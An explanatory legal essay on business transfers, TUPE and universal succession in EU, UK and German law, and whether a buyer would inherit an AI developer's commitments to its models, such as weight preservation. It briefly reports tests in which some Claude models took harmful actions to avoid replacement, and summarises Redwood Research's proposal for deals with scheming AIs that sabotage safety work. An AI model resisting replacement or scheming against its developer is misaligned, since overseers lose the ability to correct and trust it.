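# Business transfer and universal succession outside the United States, and whether they would carry a company's commitments to AI models

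## What happens to a company's promises when its business is sold?

In a business transfer, a working business passes from one owner to another, with its equipment, its customers and usually its staff. In most legal systems the buyer can take the business without the seller's debts, apart from any obligations it agrees to accept. Several systems outside the United States make exceptions. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, employment obligations pass to the buyer automatically. German law makes a buyer who goes on trading under the seller's business name liable for the debts of that business. When companies merge or divide, whole estates pass at once, including debts, which lawyers call universal succession.

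The legislators who wrote these rules had wages, loans and unpaid invoices in mind. Since 2025, at least one developer of artificial intelligence has published promises about how it will treat its own models. These are AI-directed commitments, meaning promises that a developer makes to an AI model, or to other people for the model's sake. The clearest example is a promise to keep a model's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Deleting every copy of the weights makes it impossible to run that model again. No court has decided whether a buyer of the developer's business would have to keep such a promise, so applying these rules to AI means reasoning from law made for other purposes.

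### Three ways to sell a business

Suppose a company called Hart Ltd runs a photography studio, and Ms Hart owns all its shares. The company owns cameras and an archive of negatives, employs three people and owes a bank £40,000. It has also promised a customer, for a fee, to keep her wedding negatives for thirty years. A company is a legal person, able to own property and owe debts in its own name, so Hart Ltd, rather than Ms Hart, must repay the bank and keep the promise to the customer.

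In a share sale, Ms Hart sells her shares in Hart Ltd. The company has a new owner, but it still has the archive and still owes the bank its money and the customer her thirty years of storage. If the new owner tells the company to break the storage promise, the customer can sue the same company she dealt with. Shares in large companies change hands every day without affecting the companies' contracts. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, began marketing its shares to the public on 10 November 2026, according to its *Announcements* page. Investors who buy them will own part of the company, but their purchase will not change its promises.

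In a merger, Hart Ltd might dissolve into a larger chain, Baker Ltd. Hart Ltd ceases to exist, and by operation of law Baker Ltd takes its place as owner, employer, borrower and keeper of the negatives. The customer has a different debtor from the one she chose, but she has one, and it holds the archive. (People in business often say "merger" when one company has simply bought another's shares. In law that is a share sale.)

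In an asset sale, Baker Ltd instead buys the cameras, the archive, the lease and the studio's name from Hart Ltd, and takes on the staff. The contract lists what Baker Ltd is taking, and the storage promise is not on the list. Hart Ltd is still bound by the promise, but the negatives now belong to Baker Ltd, which never promised to store them and under the ordinary rule can throw them away. The customer can claim damages from Hart Ltd, but money is a poor substitute for the photographs, and she may recover little once the company has paid out the sale proceeds and closed.

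Of these transactions, only an asset sale separates a business from its obligations. A share sale leaves the debtor in place, and a merger moves the debtor's whole legal position to another entity. An asset sale moves only what the parties name, which is why buyers like it, particularly when they suspect the seller has unknown liabilities.

### Why a debtor cannot simply hand over its debts

These transactions use two legal mechanisms. Under singular succession, which is how an asset sale works, each right and obligation passes separately under its own rules, so land, machinery and claims against customers are transferred in different ways. Under universal succession, all of an estate's assets and liabilities pass together by one legal act, without each creditor's consent. Inheritance is the oldest example. A German heir takes over the dead person's legal position, including their debts.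 Merger law similarly transfers the assets and liabilities of a company that ceases to exist.

A creditor here means anyone who can enforce an obligation owed to them, whether or not it concerns money, so the wedding customer is as much a creditor as the bank. Under singular succession, a creditor can usually transfer its claim without asking the debtor, who pays the same sum to another person and is seldom worse off. But a debtor who wants someone else to take over its obligation needs the creditor's agreement, because the value of a promise depends on who has to keep it. Without that rule, anyone with heavy debts could escape them by transferring them to a company with no money.

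Under section 415 of the German Civil Code, a debtor and a third party may agree that the third party will take over a debt, but the agreement binds the creditor only if the creditor approves. If the creditor refuses, the original debtor still owes the debt. The third party must then normally make sure the creditor is paid on time, but it owes that duty to the original debtor, and the creditor cannot enforce it. French law also requires the creditor's agreement. English law lets a party assign the benefit of a contract but not its burden. Transferring the burden requires novation, in which all the parties agree to replace the old contract with a new one.

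In an asset sale, a promise that everyone forgets also stays with the seller, whereas in a merger it transfers with everything else. This difference could matter a good deal for commitments to AI models, which lawyers drafting a sale contract might overlook.

### An obligation needs a creditor

Both mechanisms can transfer an obligation only if one exists, and a legal obligation is owed by one person to another. Human beings are persons, and the law has also given that status to companies, foundations, municipalities and states. Legislators can extend it to other things. In 2022 Spain gave legal personality to the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon, and appointed people to act for it. That required a statute, and neither the EU nor the UK has passed one for AI models.

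In the UK, the Supreme Court held in *Thaler v Comptroller-General* (2023) that a machine called DABUS could not be named as the inventor in a patent application, because the Patents Act requires an inventor to be a natural person and DABUS was not a person of any kind. In July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, published a paper that discussed legal personality for AI as something Parliament might one day create. In the EU, the European Parliament asked the Commission in 2017 to consider a special legal status for sophisticated robots, but resolved in October 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on the people and companies that supply and use AI systems, but gives the systems no rights.

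People who want to make agreements with AI models accept that AIs are not legal persons and so cannot directly use the legal system to enforce a contract. *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, begins its practical proposals from this fact. It suggests that people who represent the AI's interests make the contract on its behalf.

That suggestion depends on whom the promise is made to, a distinction that applies to all AI-directed commitments. Hart Ltd can promise the studio cat a home for life and owe nothing to anyone. If it makes the same promise in a contract with the customer who gave it the cat, it owes her something, and that obligation could pass to a buyer. A promise made only to a model is like the promise to the cat. If the developer makes the promise about the model to an employee, a customer or a foundation, there is at least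 a possible creditor. A pledge to the public falls somewhere in between, and whether it creates a legal obligation at all is a separate question.

### What Anthropic has promised

The fullest public example is Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025. Deprecation means withdrawing an old model from service. Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of every model it deployed for significant internal use from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to keep the resulting report with the weights. It said it would record any preferences the model expressed about future models, but did not promise to act on them.

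Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping the weights of old models. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse. Some users value particular old models, and researchers can still learn from them. The last reason, which Anthropic called the most speculative, was that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. Only this reason depends on models having interests of their own, so the other three would give a buyer grounds to keep the weights even if it rejected the idea of model welfare.

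A second text, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), followed on 21 January 2026. It sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants its models to have, and includes some commitments from Anthropic to the models. It restates the promise about weights with two changes. The first is an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. The second is that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. The exception is a little awkward because *Claude's Constitution* describes the commitment as one already made and links to the November text, which contains no exception. A court order to delete the weights would prevail over either version.

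The constitution also lists things Anthropic will do for Claude, which it describes as an attempt to fulfil the company's "obligations to Claude". Anthropic will explain its reasoning instead of dictating, tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation, and seek its feedback on major decisions that might affect it. It will work with Claude to find reasons for revising the norms Claude is trained on, try to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement, and try to give Claude actions that make its situation easier. It will also work to give appropriate weight to Claude's interests, seek ways to promote its wellbeing, and aim to allow it more autonomy as trust grows.

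Much of this list would be hard to enforce. Verbs such as "try", "seek" and "aim" leave wide discretion, and most items assume a continuing relationship that a buyer who shelved the models would not have. Commitments to keep a file or conduct an interview are far more definite. Askell and colleagues also left open what Claude and Anthropic owe each other, and wrote that by "constitution" they did not mean a rigid legal document. Anyone arguing that the list creates legal duties would have to address that statement.

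The November pledge lasts for Anthropic's "lifetime", so its effect would depend on the kind of sale. After a share sale, Anthropic would still exist and the pledge would continue. After an asset sale, Anthropic would also still exist, at least for a while, and it might go on honouring the pledge by keeping a copy of the weights it sold. But a buyer paying for trade secrets would probably insist on having the only copies, which would leave Anthropic with nothing to preserve. If another company absorbed Anthropic in a merger, Anthropic's lifetime would end. Read literally, the pledge would expire just when universal succession would have passed it on, and only the January promise to try would remain.

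Within days of the announcement, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out part of this problem in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. He noted that the wording makes the models' fate depend on the company's, and that Anthropic could instead commit to ensuring that someone else takes over the burden if the weights are not yet safe to release. Anthropic has not made that commitment in either text.

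Since then Anthropic has done more for one model than it promised. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying users would keep access to the model and that the model would have a newsletter for its essays, which it had asked for in its retirement interview. The company declined to commit to doing the same for every model. Because these measures are conduct rather than promises, a buyer could end them the day after a sale without breaking a commitment.

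The November pledge was still on Anthropic's website in late August 2026, and *Claude's Constitution* was online in late November. The terms given above are from the constitution's January version, and Anthropic expects to keep revising the document.

Other developers seem to have made no comparable promise. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that the pledge went beyond anything he had seen from other laboratories. In 2026 Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* compared how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google retire their models, and reported a commitment to preserve weights only from Anthropic. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* deals with access to the models. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to software developers. OpenAI may well store its old weights, but unless it has promised to do so, a buyer would inherit no commitment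 to keep them. Models with openly published weights, such as Meta's Llama, do not depend on a promise to survive because, as Tom's Guide pointed out, no single company can switch them off once the files are in circulation.

Even a buyer who kept every file might disappoint the people who care most about this. Writing for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) objected in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* to laboratories' retirement of models, because many older Claude models express strong aversion to it. It is uncertain how far those statements can be relied on, since a model's answers vary with the setting, as Anthropic concedes of its own interviews. But the complaint shows how narrow the November pledge is, since a buyer could comply in full by storing the weights and never running them.

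### Why deals with AI systems need promises that last

Some researchers care whether such promises last for reasons of safety as well as fairness to the models. Redwood Research considers an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals but is too weak to seize power. Its developer might offer to donate money to a foundation, earmarked for the AI's interests, if the AI reveals its misalignment, stops sabotaging safety work and reports the security holes it knows about. The developer often cannot check at the time whether the AI has kept its side, so most of the money would stay in escrow, perhaps for years, until better tools allow someone to judge what the AI did. Because the AI must act before it is paid, its doubts about payment are the main obstacle. The developer can offer more to make up for those doubts, but Redwood Research warns that implausibly large offers are hard to believe.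 A foundation helps because the AI then has to trust the trustees more than the company. However, whatever the developer still owes when it sells its business is subject to the ordinary rule for asset sales, so an AI that knew the rule would have reason to trust the offer less.

Three kinds of rules might prevent that result. The first passes employment obligations to whoever takes over a business, under the EU's Acquired Rights Directive and the UK's TUPE regulations. The second makes a buyer liable for the seller's debts because of how it took over the business, as German law does when the buyer keeps the business name. The third is universal succession in mergers and divisions.

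## When does a sale count as the transfer of an undertaking?

The employment rules can bind a buyer to obligations that are not in the sale contract, but only when the deal counts as the transfer of an undertaking, and many deals do not. A buyer who acquires a developer's weights without such a transfer does not automatically take over any of the developer's employment obligations.

### The test in Article 1

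The Acquired Rights Directive is the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2001/23/EC* (2001). It replaced a 1977 directive without changing its scope, so courts still rely on judgments about the older text. Under Article 1(1)(a), the Directive applies when a business, or part of one, passes to another employer through "a legal transfer or merger". Most disputes concern Article 1(1)(b), which requires the transfer of an economic entity that retains its identity. An economic entity is an organised grouping of resources whose objective is to pursue an economic activity. The activity can be ancillary to the main business, so a company's canteen or software department can qualify. Regulation 3 of TUPE contains almost the same wording, as the law firm Weightmans shows in *Does TUPE apply in the transfer of commissioning responsibilities*.

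The European Commission's *Commission report on Council Directive 2001/23/EC* (2007) set two conditions for a transfer. The employer must change, and the entity must retain its identity. A share sale does not meet the first condition, because the company remains the employer. The European Trade Union Confederation had asked for the Directive to cover changes of control as well. The Commission declined, reasoning that even if new shareholders change a business, the employees' legal position towards their employer stays the same. However, according to the law firm CMS's *Guide to TUPE* (2024), the Court of Appeal in the UK held in 2007 that a TUPE transfer could occur alongside or after a share sale in certain situations. This could matter if a new parent company starts to run the acquired business itself.

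### Seven factors from a slaughterhouse

On 27 December 1982 the Dutch company Colaris sold its slaughterhouse, with the land and certain goods, to Benedik, which began operating there on 7 February 1983. Mr Spijkers, the assistant manager, argued that his employment had passed to Benedik by operation of law. These facts come from the Advocate General's opinion, reproduced on lagen.nu.

In its 1986 judgment, *Spijkers v Gebroeders Benedik Abattoir*, the EU's Court of Justice held that judges must ask whether the seller disposed of the business as a going concern. One sign of this is that the new employer actually continues or resumes its operation. National courts decide after looking at all the facts, and in particular at seven factors:

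- the type of business
- whether tangible assets, such as buildings and equipment, pass
- the value of the intangible assets at the time of the transfer
- whether the new employer takes on the majority of the employees
- whether the customers pass
- how similar the activities are before and after
- how long the activities stop, if they stop at all

No factor decides a case alone. The six weeks between the sale and Benedik's start, for example, would count against a transfer, but other facts could easily outweigh them. The type of business also determines how much weight the other factors carry.

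### Cleaning contracts and bus routes

Ayse Süzen cleaned a school in Germany until her employer lost the cleaning contract. She challenged the new contractor's refusal to take on the dismissed cleaners, as Eurofound reported in *European Court of Justice U-turn on transfers brings uncertainty for employees* (1997). The Court of Justice held that losing a contract to a competitor is not by itself a transfer. According to Brightmine's summary, *Süzen v Zehnacker Gebäudereinigung GmbH Krankenhausservice and Lefarth GmbH* (1997), a transfer also requires the new contractor to take over either significant tangible or intangible assets or a major part of the workforce, judged by numbers and skills.

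The workforce can be enough in a trade like cleaning because there is little else to transfer. A group of people who permanently work together may be the whole economic entity. Oddly, a new contractor that hires most of the old staff must honour their existing terms, but one that hires none of them owes them nothing. Thompsons, a law firm that acts for trade unions, wrote in *Suzen v Zehnacker Gebaudereinigung GmbH Krankenhausservice* that the law would have been clearer and better for employees without the *Süzen* judgment, though it thought reports of the end of TUPE were greatly exaggerated. Others had complained that the Court's earlier approach burdened employers too heavily, and the academic article *Transfers of undertakings* describes *Süzen* as a response to that pressure.

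Four years later, the Court of Justice had to decide what happens when the staff move but the equipment does not. *Oy Liikenne Ab and Pekka Liskojärvi, Pentti Juntunen* (2001) concerned seven bus routes in the Helsinki area. The company that lost the routes had run them with 26 buses, and it dismissed 45 drivers. The new operator, Liikenne, hired all 33 of them who applied, along with 18 other drivers. It ordered 22 new buses, leased two old ones for a few months while it waited for delivery, and bought some of the drivers' uniforms. Two of the rehired drivers claimed their previous, better employment terms.

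Liikenne had taken on almost three quarters of the previous operator's drivers, and the European Commission argued that this was enough for the Directive to apply. The Court disagreed because running buses requires substantial plant and equipment, so it is not an activity "based essentially on manpower". A business that depends on such assets does not retain its identity unless a significant part of them passes to the new operator. Since the buses had not passed to Liikenne, the Directive did not apply.

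Two other points in the judgment could matter in AI deals. The Court held that a transfer does not require a contract between the old and new operators, who had none in this case. It also held that customers count as transferred if the new operator takes over their contracts, or if most of them cannot go elsewhere.

In *Grafe and Pohle* (2020), the Court of Justice qualified *Oy Liikenne*, which had seemed to make the transfer of the buses decisive. A rural district in eastern Germany had put its bus services out to tender again. The new contract would last ten years and allowed no bus older than 15, but the old operator's buses were already 13 years old on average and did not meet the new emission and accessibility standards. The new operator did not take over the buses or depots, but it hired most of the drivers and managers.

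The Court held that judges must not decide the question solely by whether the new operator took over the buses. External rules had made the old fleet useless to the new operator, and the old operator would itself have had to replace the fleet soon if it had kept the work. The drivers knew the routes, timetables and fares, and the service could not have continued without interruption if all the drivers had been new. Hiring most of them could therefore support a finding that the entity had retained its identity. The Court left that finding to the German labour court.

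### The UK's second trigger

In the UK, a dispute like *Grafe and Pohle* would probably be decided under a separate rule about service provision changes, as Lewis Silkin points out in *Acquired Rights Directive may apply even if significant tangible assets do not transfer*. This rule, which has no equivalent in the Directive, applies when a client outsources an activity, moves it from one contractor to another, or brings it back in house.

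According to CMS, the rule applies only if an organised group of employees in Great Britain has the principal purpose of carrying out the activity for that client, and the activity remains fundamentally the same. It does not cover single events or short-term tasks, contracts wholly or mainly for the supply of goods, or a change of client. The rule can apply even if no assets move, and the new contractor cannot avoid it by declining to hire anyone.

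The sale of a whole AI developer would rarely fit this rule, because a developer usually serves many customers rather than one client. The rule is more likely to apply to a developer's suppliers. Suppose a developer pays an outside company to store the weights of its retired models, and five engineers in Leeds spend all their time on that archive. If the developer moves the archive to another company, the engineers' employment would probably transfer to the new company, even if it wanted only the files.

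### Where the business is

Under Article 1(2), the Directive applies "where and in so far as" the business is in territory covered by the EU treaties. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein apply it too. TUPE's main trigger requires the business to be in the UK immediately before the transfer. The buyer can be anywhere, and CMS advises that TUPE can apply even when the work then moves abroad.

These limits would exclude most of an American developer's workforce. If Anthropic sold its assets, its staff in California would fall outside both regimes, however many Europeans used its models. An office in London or Dublin could be covered, because part of a business can be an economic entity. An office with its own managers that runs its own product would have a good chance of qualifying, but an office of a few dozen people who each belong to a different team in San Francisco might not be an organised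 grouping. If a local subsidiary employs the office's staff, a buyer may also be able to avoid the question by acquiring the subsidiary's shares, since the employer then stays the same.

The European Commission acknowledged in 2007 that cross-border transfers cause problems that the Directive does not solve. For example, it has no rules for deciding which country's law applies, although general EU rules help with individual employment contracts.

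### What counts as an economic activity

The entity must also pursue an economic activity. In early 2026, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided what that means in *Bicknell v NHS Nottingham and Nottinghamshire Integrated Commissioning Board*. Dr Bicknell worked for a local NHS body that planned and bought healthcare for Nottingham. The body made him redundant on 27 February 2020, a few weeks before it merged with five similar bodies. If the merger was a TUPE transfer and the main reason for his dismissal, the dismissal was automatically unfair.

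He lost because the tribunal had found that his employer bought medical services and did not provide them (Lewis Silkin, *TUPE takeaways what is an economic entity*, 2026). The Court of Appeal agreed that buying goods or services is not an economic activity unless the body also supplies them on a market. That definition came from competition law, and the judges thought it would be incoherent to give the term a different meaning in employment cases (Meyer, Bell and Larter, *Court of Appeal confirms commissioning of NHS services is not an 'economic activity'*, 2026). The Employment Appeal Tribunal had been less comfortable borrowing from competition law because its purposes are so different. The Court of Appeal held that EU case law bound it because the events took place before the Brexit implementation period ended, but it also thought that case law was correct.

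Most AI developers would meet this requirement easily. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions offers a service on a market, and Article 1(1)(c) covers undertakings whether or not they operate for gain. A laboratory that has never released a product is a harder case, because it buys computing power and hires researchers but supplies nothing. Its staff could argue that the definition refers to an entity's objective, and that the laboratory intends to sell something eventually. The buyer could reply that the tribunals in *Bicknell* looked at what the body did. The same doubt would apply to a foundation that only stored retired models, because it would buy disk space without offering anything on a market.

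### Three deals for an AI developer

A hypothetical developer in London has forty employees, most of them researchers. It owns its models' weights and training data, rents computing power under long contracts, and sells access to its newest model. No court seems to have applied the test to such a business, so the analysis below is based on the cases about slaughterhouses, cleaners and buses.

The developer probably resembles a bus company more than a cleaning company, because its researchers cannot serve customers without the weights and the machines to run them on. The weights are intangible, but this makes little difference because under *Süzen* a transfer can rest on intangible assets as well as tangible ones. Renting the computers also makes little difference. In *Abler* (2003), the Court of Justice held that the Directive applied when a new caterer took over a hospital's meals service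 and used the hospital's own kitchen, which had never belonged to the previous caterer. At the same time, the researchers know how the models were built and what goes wrong with them, so they are more like the drivers in *Grafe and Pohle* than like interchangeable labour.

The table applies the factors to three possible deals.

| Factor | Full asset sale | Sale of weights alone | Team hired, technology licensed |
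| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tangible assets | Pass | Stay with seller | Mostly stay with seller |
| Intangible assets | Weights, data and computing contracts pass | Only the weights pass | Seller keeps them and buyer may use them |
| Staff | Most move | None move | Most researchers move |
| Customers | Pass | Stay with seller | Usually stay with seller |
| Similar activity | Yes | Depends on buyer's use | Depends on the team's new work |
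| Interruption | Little or none | Depends on buyer's use | Perhaps none for the research |
| Likely result | Transfer | No transfer | Uncertain |

The full asset sale is clearly a transfer, because the customers get the same service from the same people. The buyer cannot choose among the employees, since everyone assigned to the business passes with it. The sale would still be a transfer if the buyer left the retired models behind. In *Oy Liikenne* the absence of the buses mattered because the routes could not run without them, whereas a developer's current service does not depend on models it has withdrawn. This limits what the employment rules can do for those models, because the whole workforce could pass to the buyer while the weights that the seller had promised to preserve stayed with the seller.

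A buyer that purchases only the weights, perhaps to study them or to improve its own model, acquires a valuable file but no organised business. CMS puts such pure asset sales, in which no goodwill or employees transfer, outside TUPE. The result could differ if the buyer also takes over the customer accounts and is serving the same model to the same people a week later. Most of the factors would then point to a transfer, even though the staff had not moved. Their absence would probably rule out a transfer in a cleaning business, but in a business that depends on its assets, a court might well find that the entity had passed. The engineers left behind could then claim that the buyer was now their employer.

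Microsoft's deal with the AI company Inflection is a well-known example of the third type. In March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several former Inflection employees. They made up nearly the whole team and included two of its co-founders, according to City AM's *CMA clears Microsoft and Inflection AI partnership after merger ruling*. Microsoft also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, which Inflection still owned.

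The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that this was a merger within its jurisdiction and then cleared it (*Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, 2024). The decision shows that a regulator can treat a team plus a licence as the acquisition of a business, even if the deal is not structured as one. It is not authority on TUPE, because the CMA had no employment claim to decide and was applying the Enterprise Act 2002, under which the main question is whether two enterprises have ceased to be distinct. *Bicknell* does not make it authority on TUPE either. The Court of Appeal held in that case that competition law and employment law share a definition of economic activity, which helps to identify an undertaking but does not show when one has changed hands.

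A deal of this type may or may not count as a transfer under TUPE. The seller keeps its company, its weights and probably its customers, and the researchers resign and sign new contracts. But Brightmine's *What constitutes a transfer of an undertaking under the TUPE Regulations 2006?* notes that a series of transactions can amount to a transfer, even if no property changes hands. A buyer that hires most of a skilled team also meets much of the test in *Süzen*, and the licence supplies the technology the team needs.

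The closest EU precedent may be *Klarenberg v Ferrotron* (2009). A German company bought the software, patents and know-how for another company's products, hired several of its engineers, and absorbed everything into its own departments. The Court of Justice held that this could still be a transfer if the acquired elements remained functionally linked in a way that let the buyer carry on the same or a similar activity. If Microsoft's new employees had been in London and had carried on developing Inflection's model under the licence, they would have had a respectable argument under *Klarenberg*. The argument would have been much weaker if they had moved straight to work on Microsoft's own models.

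A seller in this position still has its model weights, and any promise to preserve them stays with it. But it may no longer have anyone who knows how to run the models, or much income to pay for storage.

### Does automation change the result?

Bloor Research, an analyst firm, argued in 2026 that automation will weaken the protection these rules give workers. When people do most of the work, a court can find a transfer because most of the people moved. As software does more of the work, the business depends more on its assets, and the court must instead look at whether the models and other tools moved. Those pass by contract and licence, so a new provider that brings its own tools may be able to avoid a transfer.

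As evidence that the shift has begun, Bloor Research cites a 14% fall in the annual value of contracts for outsourced business processes in 2025, which the research firm ISG attributes to automation. It also cites an Everest Group estimate that automation could replace 25% to 40% of full-time jobs in the main outsourcing markets. Its own example is a service that decides insurance claims, which needed 200 people and a workflow tool five years ago. Now 15 people handle the exceptions, and a language model that the client licenses separately does the rest. If the service moves to a new provider without the model, the 15 people may lose their protection, even though they hold all the undocumented knowledge of how the work gets done. Bloor Research accepts that no EU ruling has tested this prediction, and expects most cases in the near future to be mixed.

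The general argument is sound, because the Court of Justice held in *Oy Liikenne* that the weight of each factor varies with a business's operating methods, and replacing 185 people with a language model is a large change of method. The insurance example is less convincing. If the client holds the licence, it can let the new provider use the same model, just as the hospital in *Abler* let the new caterer use its kitchen. A court could then treat the model as having transferred, in which case the greater weight on assets would help the 15 employees and would hurt them only if the new provider used a different model.

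Even then the 15 might rely on *Grafe and Pohle*, since they resemble the experienced drivers whose knowledge kept the buses running. But in that case outside rules prevented the new bus operator from using the old fleet. A provider that prefers its own model has made a commercial choice, which is closer to *Oy Liikenne*. In the UK the 15 would have a simpler argument, because a service provision change does not depend on assets. They would still have to show that they were organised to serve that client and that the activity remained fundamentally the same.

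The sale of an AI developer has the opposite effect. Bloor Research concerns outsourcing, where a new provider often has its own tools and does not want the old ones. But a buyer of an AI developer generally wants its models above all. If the models carry the identity of the business, a buyer who takes the weights and the customers is more likely to trigger a transfer, even if it leaves most of the staff behind.

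However, fewer obligations would pass to the buyer. Article 2 defines the seller as the party that ceases to be the employer and the buyer as the party that becomes the employer, and only obligations that arise from employment pass from one to the other. If three people ran a developer with the help of several thousand AI agents, its sale could count as the transfer of an undertaking, and the buyer would inherit the three people's employment contracts.

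## Which obligations does the buyer inherit with the staff?

When the sale of a business counts as the transfer of an undertaking, the buyer becomes the employer of everyone assigned to that business and takes over the seller's obligations to them. British courts have interpreted this rule generously for transferring employees who claim a benefit, but strictly for anyone else who tries to rely on it.

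### What passes on the day of the transfer

The main rule, in Article 3(1) of the EU's Acquired Rights Directive, is that the seller's rights and obligations "arising from a contract of employment or from an employment relationship" pass to the buyer automatically with the transfer. In *Rotsart de Hertaing* (1996), the Court of Justice held that employment contracts pass even if the seller and the buyer both intended otherwise.

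In the UK, regulation 4 of *The Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations 2006*, or TUPE, applies this rule in two steps. First, each employee's contract continues as if the employee had originally made it with the buyer, so a researcher who had worked for the seller for six years starts with six years' service. Second, all the seller's duties and liabilities "under or in connection with" that contract pass to the buyer, which also becomes liable for what the seller did to the employee before the transfer. Criminal liability is the only kind that always stays with the seller.

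The rule covers people the seller employed immediately before the transfer and had assigned to the business more than temporarily. It also covers anyone the seller had already dismissed because of the transfer. Otherwise a seller could dismiss its staff the week before completion and sell the business without employees.

Unlike in an ordinary asset sale, obligations pass to the buyer even if the seller never mentioned them. Article 3(2) lets member states require the seller to tell the buyer about the obligations that will pass, and the UK does. At least 28 days before the transfer, the seller must normally give the buyer each employee's age and main terms of employment, along with recent grievances, disciplinary procedures and any claims it has reason to expect. If the seller fails to do so, the employees can still enforce every obligation against the buyer, but a tribunal can order the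 seller to compensate the buyer, usually with at least £500 for each employee concerned.

Article 3(1) lets each member state decide whether the seller remains liable alongside the buyer for obligations that arose before the transfer. Under section 613a of its Civil Code, Germany keeps the seller liable for those that fall due within a year of the transfer. The UK Parliament chose not to keep the seller liable for obligations that pass to the buyer, as the Court of Appeal explained in *ABC v Huntercombe* (2026). TUPE has a few exceptions. For example, both companies can be liable for compensation for failing to consult the staff about the transfer.

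So the buyer replaces the seller as the British employee's debtor. This can leave the employee worse off if the buyer has less money than the seller, a risk that the ordinary rule requiring a creditor's consent exists to prevent. The employee can avoid the change only by refusing to transfer.

### Collective agreements and pensions

Many employees' terms come from a collective agreement, which an employer or employers' association negotiates with a trade union. Under Article 3(3), the buyer must keep observing those terms until the agreement ends or another collective agreement replaces it. Member states may shorten this period, but not to less than one year. German law makes the collective terms part of each employee's contract and generally bars the buyer from worsening them within a year of the transfer.

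TUPE treats the buyer as if it had made the collective agreement. This has limited effect, because UK law presumes that collective agreements are not legally enforceable between employer and union. An employee who wants to enforce a pay scale normally relies on a clause in her own contract that refers to the agreement.

Pensions are the largest exception. Article 3(4) excludes old-age, invalidity and survivors' benefits under company pension schemes from the automatic transfer unless a member state includes them. Member states must still protect the pension rights that employees have built up. The UK kept the exclusion in regulation 10, but the Pensions Act 2004 requires a buyer to provide a minimum pension for employees who had access to the seller's scheme.

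Some pension obligations pass to the buyer despite the exclusion. If the seller had promised to pay 8% of salary into an employee's personal pension, the buyer must pay it, because a personal pension is not an occupational scheme. In *Beckmann* (2002), the Court of Justice held that early retirement benefits for staff made redundant are not old-age benefits, so the obligation to pay them passes to the buyer.

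### Dismissals and changes to terms

Under Article 4(1), a transfer is not in itself a ground for dismissal, so the buyer cannot avoid these rights simply by dismissing everyone when it takes over. The seller and the buyer can still dismiss people for "economic, technical or organisational reasons entailing changes in the workforce". For example, a buyer that already has a payroll department and needs only one can make the surplus staff redundant if it chooses them fairly.

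Countries differ on what happens after a forbidden dismissal. In Germany the dismissal is void and the employment continues. In the UK, an employee who qualifies for protection against unfair dismissal automatically wins the claim if the transfer was the sole or principal reason for the dismissal. But the House of Lords held in *Wilson v St Helens Borough Council* (1998) that the dismissal still takes effect, so the employee usually gets compensation instead of the old job.

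Regulation 4 also voids a change to an employee's contract if the transfer is its sole or principal reason, even if the employee agrees to it. In *Daddy's Dance Hall* (1988), the Court of Justice held that an employee cannot waive the rights the Directive gives him, even in return for new benefits that leave him no worse off overall. The reasoning is that these rules are mandatory, and an employee facing a new employer is in a poor position to bargain over them.

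Regulation 18 supports this by applying the general ban on contracting out of employment rights. A clause that tries to exclude or limit TUPE has no effect, wherever it appears. The seller and the buyer can, however, share the cost between themselves. The employee still sues the buyer, but the sale contract often includes an indemnity under which the seller repays the buyer for old wage claims.

### Can an employee refuse to transfer?

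Mr Katsikas worked in a restaurant in Germany. When his employer let the restaurant to someone else, he refused to work for the new operator, and his employer dismissed him. In *Katsikas v Konstantinidis* (1992), the Court of Justice held that the Directive does not oblige an employee to work for a buyer, because people must be free to choose their employer. But it left each member state to decide what happens to the contract of an employee who refuses.

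The rules vary widely between countries. In Germany, an employee who objects in writing within a month of receiving proper information about the transfer remains employed by the seller. Objecting can be risky, because a seller that has sold its business may have no work left and can then dismiss the employee for redundancy. Still, the employee has a choice close to the one an ordinary creditor has when a debtor wants to transfer a debt to someone else.

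In the UK, an employee's objection to working for the buyer ends her employment. Under regulation 4, she is not treated as dismissed, so she normally cannot claim a redundancy payment or unfair dismissal. The seller remains liable for whatever it already owed. But if the transfer would bring a substantial change in working conditions to her material detriment, such as a move to a distant office, she can leave and claim that the employer dismissed her. French law gives employees no general right to object, and French courts have treated a refusal to work for the buyer as a resignation.

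### Benefits the buyer cannot copy

Some promises make sense only while the seller is the employer. According to Personnel Today's *Employers left guessing about transfers and PRP*, Ms French and her colleagues worked for the supermarket company Sainsbury's, and their contracts entitled them to take part in its profit-sharing scheme. Their employment eventually passed to MITIE, a services company with no control over Sainsbury's shares or the scheme, and they argued that their right to profit-sharing had passed with it.

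In *MITIE Managed Services v French* (2002), the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) agreed that MITIE owed the employees something, but not the original scheme. If continuing in that scheme would be absurd, impossible or unjust, the employees have a right to take part in one of "substantial equivalence", in the words of Brightmine's *MITIE Managed Services Ltd v French and others*. The EAT wanted a reading that preserved the value of the promise without requiring MITIE to do something it couldn't. The decision left open how a tribunal should measure equivalence between, for example, shares in a supermarket chain and a bonus tied to a cleaning contractor's profits.

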